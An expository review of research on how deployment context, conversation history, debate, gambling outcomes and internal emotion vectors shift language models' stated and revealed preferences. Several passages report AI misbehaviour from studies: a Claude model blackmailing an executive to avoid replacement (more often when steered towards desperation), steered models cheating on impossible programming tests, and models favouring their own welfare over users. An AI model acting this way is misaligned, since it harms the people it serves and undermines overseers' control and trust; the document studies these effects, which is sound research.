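Persona prompts and most emotional prompts ask a model to behave differently, but in ordinary use much of the text around a choice does not. A user may want a news article that has to favour one of two options, or may raise a question at the end of a long chat about something else. If the model's preferences shift in these cases, nobody asked for the shift, so it resembles the effect of an incidental emotion more closely than an imitation of Bernie Sanders does.

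### One choice in five writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues varied the deployment context, the larger task within which a model makes a choice. They used four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script) and a neutral condition with only the question. They named the task in a line before the question, and in a line after the options they told the model to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before giving its answer. The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together they made more than 1.2 million choices, about half between countries and half between outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*.

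The country experiment used 15 countries and six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people, and two had factual answers (democracy and life expectancy). For each question and each pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the model favoured different countries in the two contexts. In Llama 3.3 70B, 22 of 60 tests (37%) found a significant difference. The rate across all five models was also 37%, with individual models ranging from 15 of 60 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 33 of 60 (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

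For comparison, Trhlik and colleagues reran the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded instructions, and again at five other temperatures. Rewording gave a significant result in 3 of 30 tests (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%). They counted any result with p below 0.05 as significant, so chance would make about 5% of the tests significant. Temperature therefore had no detectable effect. The rewording results could also be due to chance, which would produce three or more significant results in 30 tests about 19% of the time.

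This test adds up shifts over all 105 pairs of countries, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel. A second test, on each country's rank, avoids that problem and corrects for the number of comparisons. It found significant differences in 36% of comparisons between contexts and 9% of comparisons between wordings. Rewording moved a country by an average of 0.36 places out of 15, while changing the context moved it by about one place on the questions of taste, roughly three times as far. But the control used only one alternative wording per context, in one model, and only for countries, and there is no such control for the fitted utilities.

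The direction of the shifts is better evidence that they are systematic. Trhlik and colleagues measured how far each model ranked the richer countries of the Global North above those of the Global South. On questions of taste, Llama 3.3 70B ranked the northern countries an average of 2.7 places higher in the neutral condition and 0.7 places higher in a vlog script. Relative to their own averages, all five models ranked southern countries higher in the vlog and northern countries higher in the neutral condition. On the factual questions, Llama's gap was 7.5 places in every context. This is the largest gap possible with seven northern and eight southern countries, so context can only have reordered countries within each group.

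Written reasoning didn't cause the effect, since the number of significant tests rose from 22 to 41 when Llama 3.3 70B had to answer without it. Llama's choices were also steadier without reasoning, which makes a shift of the same size easier to detect. Differences in steadiness could also explain why some models have more significant tests than others, so Claude's 33 don't prove that context shifts its preferences more than Llama's.

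### Which utilities move

For the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues chose 50 outcomes about money, human lives, animals, the power of AI systems, the model's own survival and world events. In every context, each model compared all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order. The researchers then fitted a separate set of Thurstonian utilities for each context.

The rankings of the 50 outcomes in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. A high correlation leaves room for many such local changes, and the formula for rank correlation shows how much:

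ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places an outcome moves and n is the number of outcomes. With n = 50, a correlation of 0.96 is what we would see if every outcome moved by about four places.

The 60.8% figure makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because each outcome had ten chances to differ, one for each pair of contexts. Only 21.9% of the individual comparisons were significant, and the average move was 2.5 places. Rankings can also change when the quantity being ranked hardly does. In a side experiment, nine models wrote free-form texts, which the researchers scored for emotion and personality. The models' ranking varied a lot between contexts, although the scores typically differed from those of a reference text by only 0.3 percentage points.

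Outcomes about animals moved by 3.1 places on average and those about human lives by 2.9, compared with 1.4 for world events. The 14 outcomes about human lives were one death averted and one healthy year of life added in each of seven world regions. Qwen's rankings of these outcomes correlated at only 0.42 between its two most different contexts. For Mistral's rankings of outcomes about its own survival, the correlation fell to 0.40, but with only four outcomes, one overtaking two others is enough to cause that.

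Preference shifts were 39% larger for pairs of contexts that included the Reddit post than for other pairs. In that context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked debts and a crash in the US housing market higher than it did elsewhere. These are odd things for an agent to want, but they make more sense as material for a post.

Context also changed how Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself against preventing one death, a choice that safety researchers care about. It ranked stopping the AI system higher in six of the seven regions in a school essay, in two regions in a vlog script, and in none in the other three contexts. An evaluator who used only the neutral prompt would have concluded that Claude always puts the human life first.

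### How much exchange rates vary

Exchange rates between outcomes varied across contexts by a median factor of 2.47. Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's, |μ(A)/μ(B)|, in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. One advantage of dividing utilities is that it cancels the unit of the scale, so a context that only makes the choices noisier leaves the ratio unchanged.

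Because a ratio depends on the arbitrary zero of the scale, the researchers set the utility of "No change from the current state occurs" to zero in every context. This is a sensible convention, but it makes the ratio depend on how the model ranks the status quo, which can also change with context. Suppose A and B have utilities of 1 and 0.1, an exchange rate of 10. In a second context, the model chooses between A and B exactly as before, but the utility of the status quo is 0.1 lower. Resetting the status quo to zero raises the utilities of A and B to 1.1 and 0.2, so the exchange rate falls to 5.5. Something like this probably happened in the data, because Mistral ranked the status quo unusually low in the Reddit post context.

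The example also shows why ratios become unstable when an outcome is worth almost the same as no change. The table's last column gives the variation that 5% of pairs exceeded.

| Model | Largest ratio ÷ smallest, median pair | Average over two contexts, median pair | Largest ratio ÷ smallest, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 | 1.30 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15 | 1.45 | 10.1 |
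| Qwen3-30B | 2.33 | 1.52 | 45.7 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 1.54 | 155.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 1.85 | 75.8 |

Taking absolute values creates the opposite problem. If an outcome is mildly good in one context and equally bad in another, the ratio stays the same and doesn't show the reversal.

Comparing the largest and smallest of five values also exaggerates the typical change. If the logarithm of an exchange rate is normally distributed across contexts with standard deviation s, the largest and smallest of five values differ by 2.33s on average, while two values picked at random differ by 1.13s. A 2.47-fold range implies an s of about 0.39, and so a 1.55-fold difference between two random contexts, which matches the pairwise average that Trhlik and colleagues report. The two numbers therefore describe the same amount of variation, and 1.55 is the better estimate of how much an exchange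 rate changes when a model moves from one task to another.

Neither number separates the effect of context from measurement error. If error alone gave the logarithm a standard deviation of 0.1, measuring the same context five times would produce a 1.26-fold range, and an error of 0.2 would produce a 1.59-fold range. Repeated measurements within one context would show how large the error is, but the study reports none for exchange rates. When Qwen answered without written reasoning, its median range was only 1.36-fold. Reasoning may strengthen the effect of context, or it may add noise to the ratios.

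Trhlik and colleagues also divided the utility of saving a life by the utility of a large sum of money. This ratio varied 1.89-fold at the median, but it doesn't measure the change in price, because utility isn't proportional to money. It therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the price a model puts on a life can nearly double. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1.5 and every tenfold increase adds 0.5. A life with a utility of 1.5 is worth $1 million. If a new context raises its utility to 2, the ratio grows only 1.33-fold, but the life is now worth $10 million. The change in price could be much larger or much smaller than 1.89-fold. Mazeika and colleagues' method would avoid this problem, because it finds the sum of money with the same utility as the life.

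Exchange rates probably depend on context, but the study doesn't establish by how much. Its findings about the order of preferences, such as the change in Claude's choice between a human life and restraints on an AI system, are more reliable because they don't depend on a utility scale's zero point or unit.

### Why the neutral prompt is also a context

Researchers usually ask a model the bare question and treat the answer as the model's own preference. Trhlik and colleagues found that this neutral condition was often at one end of the range of contexts, rather than in the middle, where it should be if each writing task pulled the model's own preference in a different direction. Its country rankings leaned furthest towards the North. Its utility rankings differed from those in other contexts by 2.7 places on average, compared with 3.0 for the Reddit post and about 2.3 for each of the other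 three tasks.

The models' reasoning in the neutral condition had a distinct style as well. It was formal, used almost the same vocabulary as the news articles, and contained more hedging words such as "perhaps" and "might" than in any other condition. We would expect this because a language model has to continue some text, and a bare question with two labelled options looks like part of an exam or a survey. Similarly, Raghunathan and Pham's neutral participants imagined an ordinary day, which put them in an ordinary mood rather than no mood at all.

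Giving every model the same neutral prompt is still useful for comparing them, but there is no special reason to think the prompt reveals what a model prefers when nothing influences it.

It is also unclear whether the writing tasks change preferences at all. A journalist may recommend one holiday to newspaper readers and another to friends without any change in their own taste. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a shift in the model's preferences from a shift in its estimate of what the user expects. They chose writing tasks partly because a task, unlike a persona, doesn't change who the model is supposed to be. But a vlog script is written in the voice of the person who will read it out, so it comes close to a persona prompt. An experiment could separate the explanations by having the model write the post and then asking it, in a separate question, to choose for itself.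 The shift would look more like a mood if it persisted in that choice, and more like writing for an audience if it didn't.

### Asking Claude what it prefers

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes a similar test on a more capable model. The model chose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600, and Anthropic turned its choices into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players by their wins and losses. In the standard prompt, Anthropic told the model that the choice was entirely its own. Variations included a casual rewording, a version in which other agents would complete the leftover tasks, and requests to pick the most enjoyable, engaging or helpful task.

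Apart from the request for the most helpful task, the correlations between framings ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. These are lower than the correlations between writing tasks, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the 50 outcomes ranked during the writing tasks ranged from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease and were easier to tell apart. The ranking by helpfulness correlated at only 0.48 with the standard one. Anthropic concludes that what the model wants to do differs from what it considers most helpful. In that case the two wordings are different questions, and the low correlation isn't evidence of an unstable preference.

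A second test is better evidence that context has an effect. The model chose between a change that would benefit models like itself, such as being able to form lasting relationships, and a small benefit to a user, such as saving several hours of work. When the question didn't mention who was asking, Mythos Preview chose the change for models 59% of the time. The figure rose to 83% and 91% under two other framings, one that introduced the questioners as Anthropic's model welfare team and one that included a warning that training may have taught models to undervalue their own welfare. (The card is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which framing.) Claude Opus 4.6 went from 47% to 80% with the mention of the team and to 90% with the warning.

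Ordinary rewording had a much smaller effect. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, and Mythos Preview departed from its own majority answer only 8% of the time. A preference can therefore look very stable under rewording and still move by 24 percentage points or more when the prompt hints at what the questioner would like to hear. The models kept the same ranking under all three framings, with Mythos Preview the most willing to choose its own benefit. But under the default framing, it chose that benefit only 12% of the time when the alternative was preventing a minor harm, such as an insult to a user.

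### Ratings with earlier ratings in view

Unlike a writing task, which is in place from the start, a conversation builds up over time. Each answer the model gives becomes part of the input for the next question, so measuring a preference can itself change the model's state.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, measured this effect. They asked models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In one condition, each question came in a separate prompt. In a second, the model could see its own earlier answers, and in a third it rated all the outcomes in one list. The researchers described the ratings with a power function,

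rating = β × amount^ρ,

fitted separately to gains and losses. A ρ of 1 means that twice the money brings twice the reported feeling, and a ρ near zero means that the amount hardly matters. They repeated the experiment with stock-market gains and losses in percent. Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, ran in all three conditions.

| What the model sees | ρ for gambles | ρ for stocks |
|---|---|---|
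| One outcome at a time | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| Its own earlier ratings | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All outcomes together | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

With a ρ of 0.2, a model that rates a £1 gain at 20 would rate a £10 gain at about 32. With a ρ of 0.95, a model would rate the £10 gain almost nine times as high as the £1 gain.

When each outcome appeared in a separate prompt, eight of the nine chat models that Marks and Vollberg tested also rated gains as more intense than losses of the same size. The ninth gave a mixed result. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only halfway to the bottom. Human participants in the same task rate the two about equally. The asymmetry mostly weakened or disappeared once the model could compare outcomes, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses as slightly more intense than gains when all the gambling outcomes appeared together.

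The same models' choices between gambles and sure amounts showed little of this asymmetry. The loss-aversion coefficient λ was between 0.88 and 1.59 across models, with 1 as the neutral value. In the two models tested in every condition, it stayed between about 1.0 and 1.3 whatever information the model was given. Most of the models that rated gains so highly followed the average payoffs closely when choosing. They should have accepted gambles with poor odds if their ratings had measured a utility function that also guided their choices.

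The models may simply have learned how to use the scale. A model shown only a £1 gain has no reason to reserve the top of the scale for larger gains. Marks and Vollberg favour the explanation that the model constructs its valuation when asked, as psychologists have long argued people do. They point out that a choice always involves a comparison, so their results don't prove that ratings and choices draw on different values. Including earlier ratings also makes the prompt longer, and asking for a list changes the answer format. But the second condition still asked one question at a time, and ρ rose there too, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

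This makes the effect of a mood harder to measure. Asking 40 rating questions after an emotional story in the same conversation would mix the effect of the story with the effect of the earlier answers, which could be larger. Forced choices seem less affected, at least for small sums of money.

### Values across topics and over long conversations

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of how unrelated conversation affects a model's values. It covered 19 open models, all now several generations old. Each model first chatted briefly with a copy of itself that played a human user. The topic was a joke, a poem, a chess game, a point of grammar or the Battle of Hastings. The model then filled in a psychological questionnaire about ten values, including benevolence, security and power.

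When the models were given no persona, Mixtral-Instruct was the most stable. Its rankings of the ten values after different topics had an average correlation of 0.84. For the base version of LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation was only 0.17, so changing the topic, for example to chess, could reorder most of its stated values.

Kovač and colleagues gave models personas and tested whether the characters kept their order on each value across conversation topics, for example whether Gandalf always valued benevolence more than another Tolkien character did. For Mixtral-Instruct, the correlation between the characters' orders after different topics was 0.42 for fictional characters and 0.51 for famous people. Among real people, the equivalent correlation is 0.57 over two years of childhood and 0.66 over eight years from the age of 20. As the conversation grew from three messages to nine, the characters'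 order became less stable, but each character's own ranking of values did not. This happened because all the characters were moving towards the values the model expressed without a persona.

Newer models also tend to lose an assigned character. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) prompted Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B to express strong or weak benevolence in the first turn, and the effect faded towards neutral over 100 turns.

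In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be cold became warmer as the conversation went on, and those told to be sarcastic became less hostile, each moving towards its own default style. The models in *Model vs. User* (2026), which had no instructions about values, first expressed their own values strongly and then softened towards the user's.

This fading resembles a person's mood wearing off with time, but a model's state changes only when its input does. After 100 turns, the instruction is still in the input, among a growing amount of other text. Starting a new conversation removes its effect at once.

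The default character can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked an internal measure of how closely three open models resembled their usual assistant character. The measure fell most often in long conversations about philosophy or therapy and was generally stable in conversations about coding. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier research which found that LLaMA-2-70B drifted from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. A conversation's content therefore seems to matter as much as its length.

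Drift isn't universal, however. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated repeated conversations between personas and found that at most 6.4% of them changed their position on values, even by its stricter criterion. It compared each persona's position in its first two conversations with its position over the whole history, which includes those two. This makes drift look smaller and misses any change already complete by then.

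In some models, an emotional tone can build up instead of fading. When simulated users kept criticising Claude Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 for a mistake, the models expressed more distress with each turn. Anthropic reports that later models, including Mythos Preview, tend not to do this. Its test measured the emotion in the text, not whether the models' choices changed.

### Earlier answers as clues to a character

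Such effects may occur because a model treats its earlier answers as evidence of the character it is playing. Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, tested an extreme case with Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.1 8B. A persona prompt first made the model give either safe or dangerous advice. The model then answered yes or no to nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami. When Radmard copied only these questions and answers into a new conversation, they usually shifted the model towards the original persona. Answers from a dangerous persona raised the probability of dangerous advice, although nothing in the text mentioned safety.

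This is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Radmard selected the questions that best distinguished the personas, and measured the probability of prepared answers instead of the advice the model would give. In one variation, which removed the persona prompt before the nonsense questions, the effect in Mistral reversed. The moderators of the forum LessWrong also rejected the post. If the result holds up, it shows that a few apparently meaningless answers can carry a persona into later answers, but not that this is common.

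### Debate and reading

Arguments made during a conversation can also change a model's position. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. Those choices changed in 40.6% of cases for GPT-5 and 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, so the change in a model's stated position was a poor guide to how much its behaviour changed.

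Reading had a smaller effect in an experiment where nobody was trying to persuade the model. After reading up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. When models searched for material themselves, their stated positions changed in at most 10.8% of cases.

Geng and colleagues drew many of the debate questions from cases where models disagree, and a model may have no firm position on such questions to begin with. The results also concern opinions rather than utilities, and a good argument can change an agent's opinion of a policy without changing its values.

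### Wins and losses

Of everything in a model's history, past gains and losses bear most directly on its attitude to risk. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), six models played a slot machine that paid three times the stake with a probability of 30%, so each bet lost 10% on average. They started with $100 and could stop at any time. In one version every bet was $10, and in the other the model chose a bet between $5 and $100.

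When models chose their own bets, the share of their balance they staked rose by 58% after a loss and by 28% after a win. Part of the rise after a loss occurs because the loss shrinks the balance. A model that bets $20 out of $100, loses, and bets $20 again has raised its share from 20% to 25% without raising its bet. Lee and colleagues recognise this and treat the figure as a measure of exposure to risk. They also count every fall in the share as zero, so even a model that picked its bets at random would show an average rise.

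A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the chance to respond to a loss matters. Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when the stake was fixed at $70, in 5% when it chose a stake once at the start, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. It usually stopped after its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could revise the stake. Imitation explains little of the general pattern, because showing the models an example of a player who raised the stakes increased bankruptcy in only one of six tests.

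Even this doesn't show that losing puts a model in a different state. A loss changes the balance as well as the conversation, and a player with $30 has different options from a player with $100. An experimenter would need to compare models with the same balance but different histories, for example $80 after two losses and $80 after a win and several losses. There is also some evidence that wins and losses have little effect on models. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1's estimates of a slot machine's risk and fairness settled within a few rounds and hardly changed over the next several dozen.

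## What changes inside the model when its preferences shift

Most experiments so far have changed what a model reads and recorded what it chose, without looking at what happened inside the model. An angry story, a hostile user and a run of losses might each affect the next answer in a different way, or they might all act through one internal state. Human mood is a shared state of this kind, which is why psychologists can induce a mood with a film and then detect it in how people gamble.

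Whether a model has a state that functions like a mood depends on what causes the state and what the state changes, not on whether the model feels anything. *Do bots feel bad?* uses the term "functional valence" for a state that plays the role of pleasantness or unpleasantness, whether or not it comes with conscious experience.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such states in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who feels that emotion. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If h̄(e) is the average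 for emotion e and h̄ is the average over all the emotions, the emotion vector is

v(e) = h̄(e) − h̄.

Finally, they removed the main directions in which activations vary during neutral text. An emotion's activity at any later token is how far the activations at that token point along the emotion's vector.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, raising the number of milligrams from a safe dose to a dangerous one makes the "afraid" vector more active just before the reply. The vectors' main axis of variation runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness.

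### Effects on preferences between activities

To test whether the vectors matter for preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities that range from appealing to repugnant. The model compared all 4,032 ordered pairs (64 × 63), so each pair appeared in both orders, and the researchers read its preference from the logits for A and B. They summarised the results as Elo scores. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with score R(x) beats one with score R(y) with probability

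P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(x) − R(y))/400)),

which is the softmax rule for two options in different units. Someone trusting the model with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active each vector was while the model read the description. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Picking the strongest of 171 vectors doesn't explain correlations this large, since with 64 activities the largest correlation among 171 vectors unrelated to the scores would typically be about 0.35 in magnitude. But the correlations could arise simply because repugnant activities have unpleasant descriptions.

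Steering gives better evidence of an effect on choice. The researchers added a vector to the model's activations on the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. A 212-point lead corresponds to winning 77% of comparisons, and a 303-point deficit to winning 15%. Across the 35 vectors they tested, a vector's correlation with preference predicted the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85).

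Like Gilg and colleagues' steering of task choices, this experiment attaches a good or bad signal to one option, as an integral emotion would. A mood is present whichever option the agent picks, so neither experiment tests mood.

In another experiment, the researchers steered the model throughout a task, which is closer to a mood. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that its company plans to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering it equally far towards "calm" lowered the rate to zero. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so a single scale from bad to good can't describe these effects, just as it couldn't describe the choices of sad and anxious people.

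When the researchers added a vector that pushed the model strongly towards anger, it exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. This fits Loewenstein's view that intense emotion can override deliberation. But the emotions in this experiment lasted through the task only because the researchers kept adding the vector, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could sustain an emotion by itself.

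### Whether an emotion persists

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. They found no persistence like that of a person who has just received terrible news and stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. In eight prompts where the user's emotion differed from the one a helpful assistant would express, the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was almost uncorrelated with their activity at the start of the reply (r = 0.11). For example, "calm" was inactive during a frantic message and became active as the model began a measured answer.

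The model has one set of emotion vectors for whoever is speaking and a second, nearly perpendicular set for the other party. It uses both sets for users, fictional characters and the assistant. The researchers did not find a set reserved for the assistant's own emotions.

They also searched for a lasting emotion more directly, by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character hides an emotion or talks about something unrelated to it. The classifier picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for random guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. This is evidence against a lasting emotion encoded along a single direction, but the network could still encode one in some other way.

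One such way is attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier text. At each layer, the network stores two lists of numbers for every token j, a key k_j and a value v_j. To process a later token, it computes a query q, compares it with the stored keys and takes a weighted sum of the values:

Σ_j a_j v_j, where a_j is proportional to exp(q · k_j / √d).

Here d is the length of a key, and the weights a_j add up to 1. The model can therefore look up a sad passage from 2,000 words earlier when it becomes relevant, without keeping sadness active in the meantime.

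Sofroniew and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared two versions of a prompt. The user said a marriage was going well in one version and badly in the other, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" vector's activation still differed between the versions while the model read about the party, and the difference was pronounced just before the reply.

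Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether stored information of this kind can change a choice when the text stays the same. They had seven open-weight models describe visits to two meaningless places, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They then ran the finished text through the model again and, during the visits to one zone, added a vector that separates pleasant passages from unpleasant ones. Finally, they switched the vector off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

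Although only the stored keys and values differed between conditions, more positive steering made five of the seven models favour the steered zone more. The effect reversed in those five when the question was which zone to avoid, so the vector hadn't just made the zone's name a more likely answer. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects.

In ordinary use nobody steers the model, so the input explains any mood held in the stored keys and values. The experiment shows that the keys and values stored for a passage can contain an evaluation as well as the facts. Steering hardly affected how well most of the models could repeat the passages word for word.

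Training seems to connect these evaluations to choice. In OLMo-2-32B, the effect was small before direct preference optimisation and close to its final size afterwards. This training stage teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The base model already had the direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant passages.

### How this compares with a human mood

Human moods outlast their causes, and so do the model's stored keys and values, which stay unchanged until the conversation ends. Berg and Kaiser cite work by Sauers and colleagues in which a short steering intervention left emotional traces detectable hundreds of tokens later. Unlike a mood, which acts on a person continuously, a stored value affects a later token only in proportion to the attention it receives.

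Moods also affect decisions unrelated to their cause, but the evidence for this in models is weaker. In Berg and Kaiser's experiment, the good or bad signal became attached to a zone, and the model then chose between zones. When they rewrote the text so that someone called Maya made the visits, steering her visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had. The model also predicted that a third person who had never seen either zone would share the preference. This looks more like a stored judgment that a zone is good than a mood in the agent choosing.

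Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, propose a suitable test of whether a state spreads. They would attribute a welfare-like state to a model only if the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that induced it. For example, an experimenter could steer the model while it reads an unrelated passage, switch the steering off, and then offer it gambles. Tak and colleagues changed choices between lotteries by steering for fear, but they applied the steering while the model was deciding. Ho and colleagues placed angry stories before an unrelated game, and the average effect was small at most.

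Moods fade over time, whereas Claude's "desperate" vector closely tracked the situation, as an integral emotion does. It became more active as the model repeatedly failed a programming test and less active as soon as the model passed. The stored record of the failures doesn't decay, but new text can draw attention away from it because attention weights add up to 1. This could be one reason some effects of context weaken over a long conversation, although nobody has shown that it explains why personas fade.

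In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that duration is only part of what is missing. In people, fear also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action. They say Claude's emotion vectors only change what the model writes, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. But that structure doesn't fix where attention goes, since the attention weights a_j depend on the activations. Steering towards fear could therefore make a model attend more to threats, but Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments don't show whether it does.

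Some evidence suggests that steering can change how a model works through a problem. *Do bots feel bad?* describes an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a maze with good and bad tiles. Steering along the direction associated with bad tiles made the model doubt its answers to unrelated questions and repeatedly restart its reasoning. The same paper lists four biases that moods produce in people and animals, which affect attention, memory, the interpretation of ambiguous cues and sensitivity to losses. Tak and colleagues found that steering a model toward fear increased its loss aversion, which resembles the bias in sensitivity to losses. To test for the bias in interpreting ambiguous cues, researchers could teach a model that one signal means a reward and another a penalty, then show it an unrelated sad passage followed by a signal halfway between the two.

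### Asking a model about its state

Coda-Forno et al. and Ben-Zion et al. used anxiety questionnaires to check the effect of their emotional texts. These questionnaires help predict a model's choices only if whatever changes its answers also changes its behavior. Kocielnik et al. tested this assumption for risk-taking by adding the same direction to a model's activations while it filled in a questionnaire and, separately, while it played a game.

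The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B. They used two questionnaires, one about risky activities and one about general personality, and two games, the card and balloon tasks. The table gives the median effect of each kind of direction as a multiple of the standard deviation for random directions. The researchers counted an effect only if it was above 3.5.

| Source of the direction | Effect on risk-taking | Effect on self-reports |
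|---|---|---|
| The model's own bold and cautious choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Stronger steering didn't close the gap between self-reports and behaviour. Only the instructions changed both, and their effect on behaviour came mostly from surface cues.

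The directions that move self-reports are also nearly perpendicular to those that move behaviour. When the researchers removed whatever the choice-based directions shared with the self-report directions, 92% of the effect on behaviour remained. By combining a direction of each kind, they could make a model report more caution while taking more risks, or the reverse. Reported and actual risk-taking moved opposite ways in 69% to 89% of these attempts, depending on the model.

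None of the directions behaves like a general mood. A choice-based direction from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, whereas fear should make a person more careful in both the card game and the balloon game.

A study that measures mood by asking can therefore go wrong in two ways. The model may report more anxiety while its choices stay the same. This could be what happened when GPT-4's anxiety score rose after traumatic stories, since nobody tested its choices. Or the model's choices may change without any change in what it reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that models steered with a direction for pain don't report pain, however the experimenter words the question. Similarly, steering Claude towards desperation made it cheat far more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its written reasoning.

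Kocielnik and colleagues studied only risk-taking in four fairly small models, so their results don't prove that anxiety questionnaires are uninformative. But a researcher who claims that an emotional prompt has made a model more cautious needs to show that the model makes more cautious choices.

### Stated preferences and costly choices

Other work has found better agreement between what models say and what they do. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour. It drew on animal welfare research, which measures how strongly an animal wants something by making it give up something else. According to Berg and Kaiser, the models' stated preferences between conversation topics often predicted their choices in a virtual environment, even when those choices required a sacrifice.

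These results are compatible with those of Kocielnik and colleagues because the questions differ. A model that names its favourite topic and later pays to discuss it is answering almost the same question twice, whereas a model that rates itself as adventurous and then plays a card game has to apply a general description to a specific case. Kocielnik and colleagues cite their earlier finding that models' stated intentions for a specific task agree with their behaviour, but only within the same session and for behaviour the model can control. This suggests that asking a model whether it would accept a particular gamble is more informative than asking how anxious it is.

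Within a session, a model's choices may also match its stated preferences simply because its earlier answer is still in the context and it stays consistent with that answer. An experimenter can rule this out by asking about the preference and offering the choice in separate conversations.

### Experienced utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the term "experienced utility" for how good an outcome feels when it happens, as distinct from the utility that describes choices. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren and colleagues try to measure a functional version of experienced utility in language models, and they state that current models are not necessarily conscious.

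Researchers collected conversations that included routine office work, creative projects, abuse from users and attempts to break a model's safety rules. They placed two conversations in a model's input, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" They fitted Thurstonian utilities to the answers of 56 models. Separately, they asked each model to rate its happiness from 1 to 7 after a single conversation.

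The comparisons were fairly coherent, and more so in larger models. Across 42 models, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47. A linear probe on the activations of open-weight models predicted the models' comparisons with 82.9% accuracy, close to the 84.6% from utilities fitted to the comparisons themselves.

The zero of a fitted utility scale is arbitrary, so Ren and colleagues used another technique to locate a neutral point between good and bad experiences. Relative to that point, positive personal reflection scored +2.30, coding +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33 and attempts to break the safety rules −1.63.

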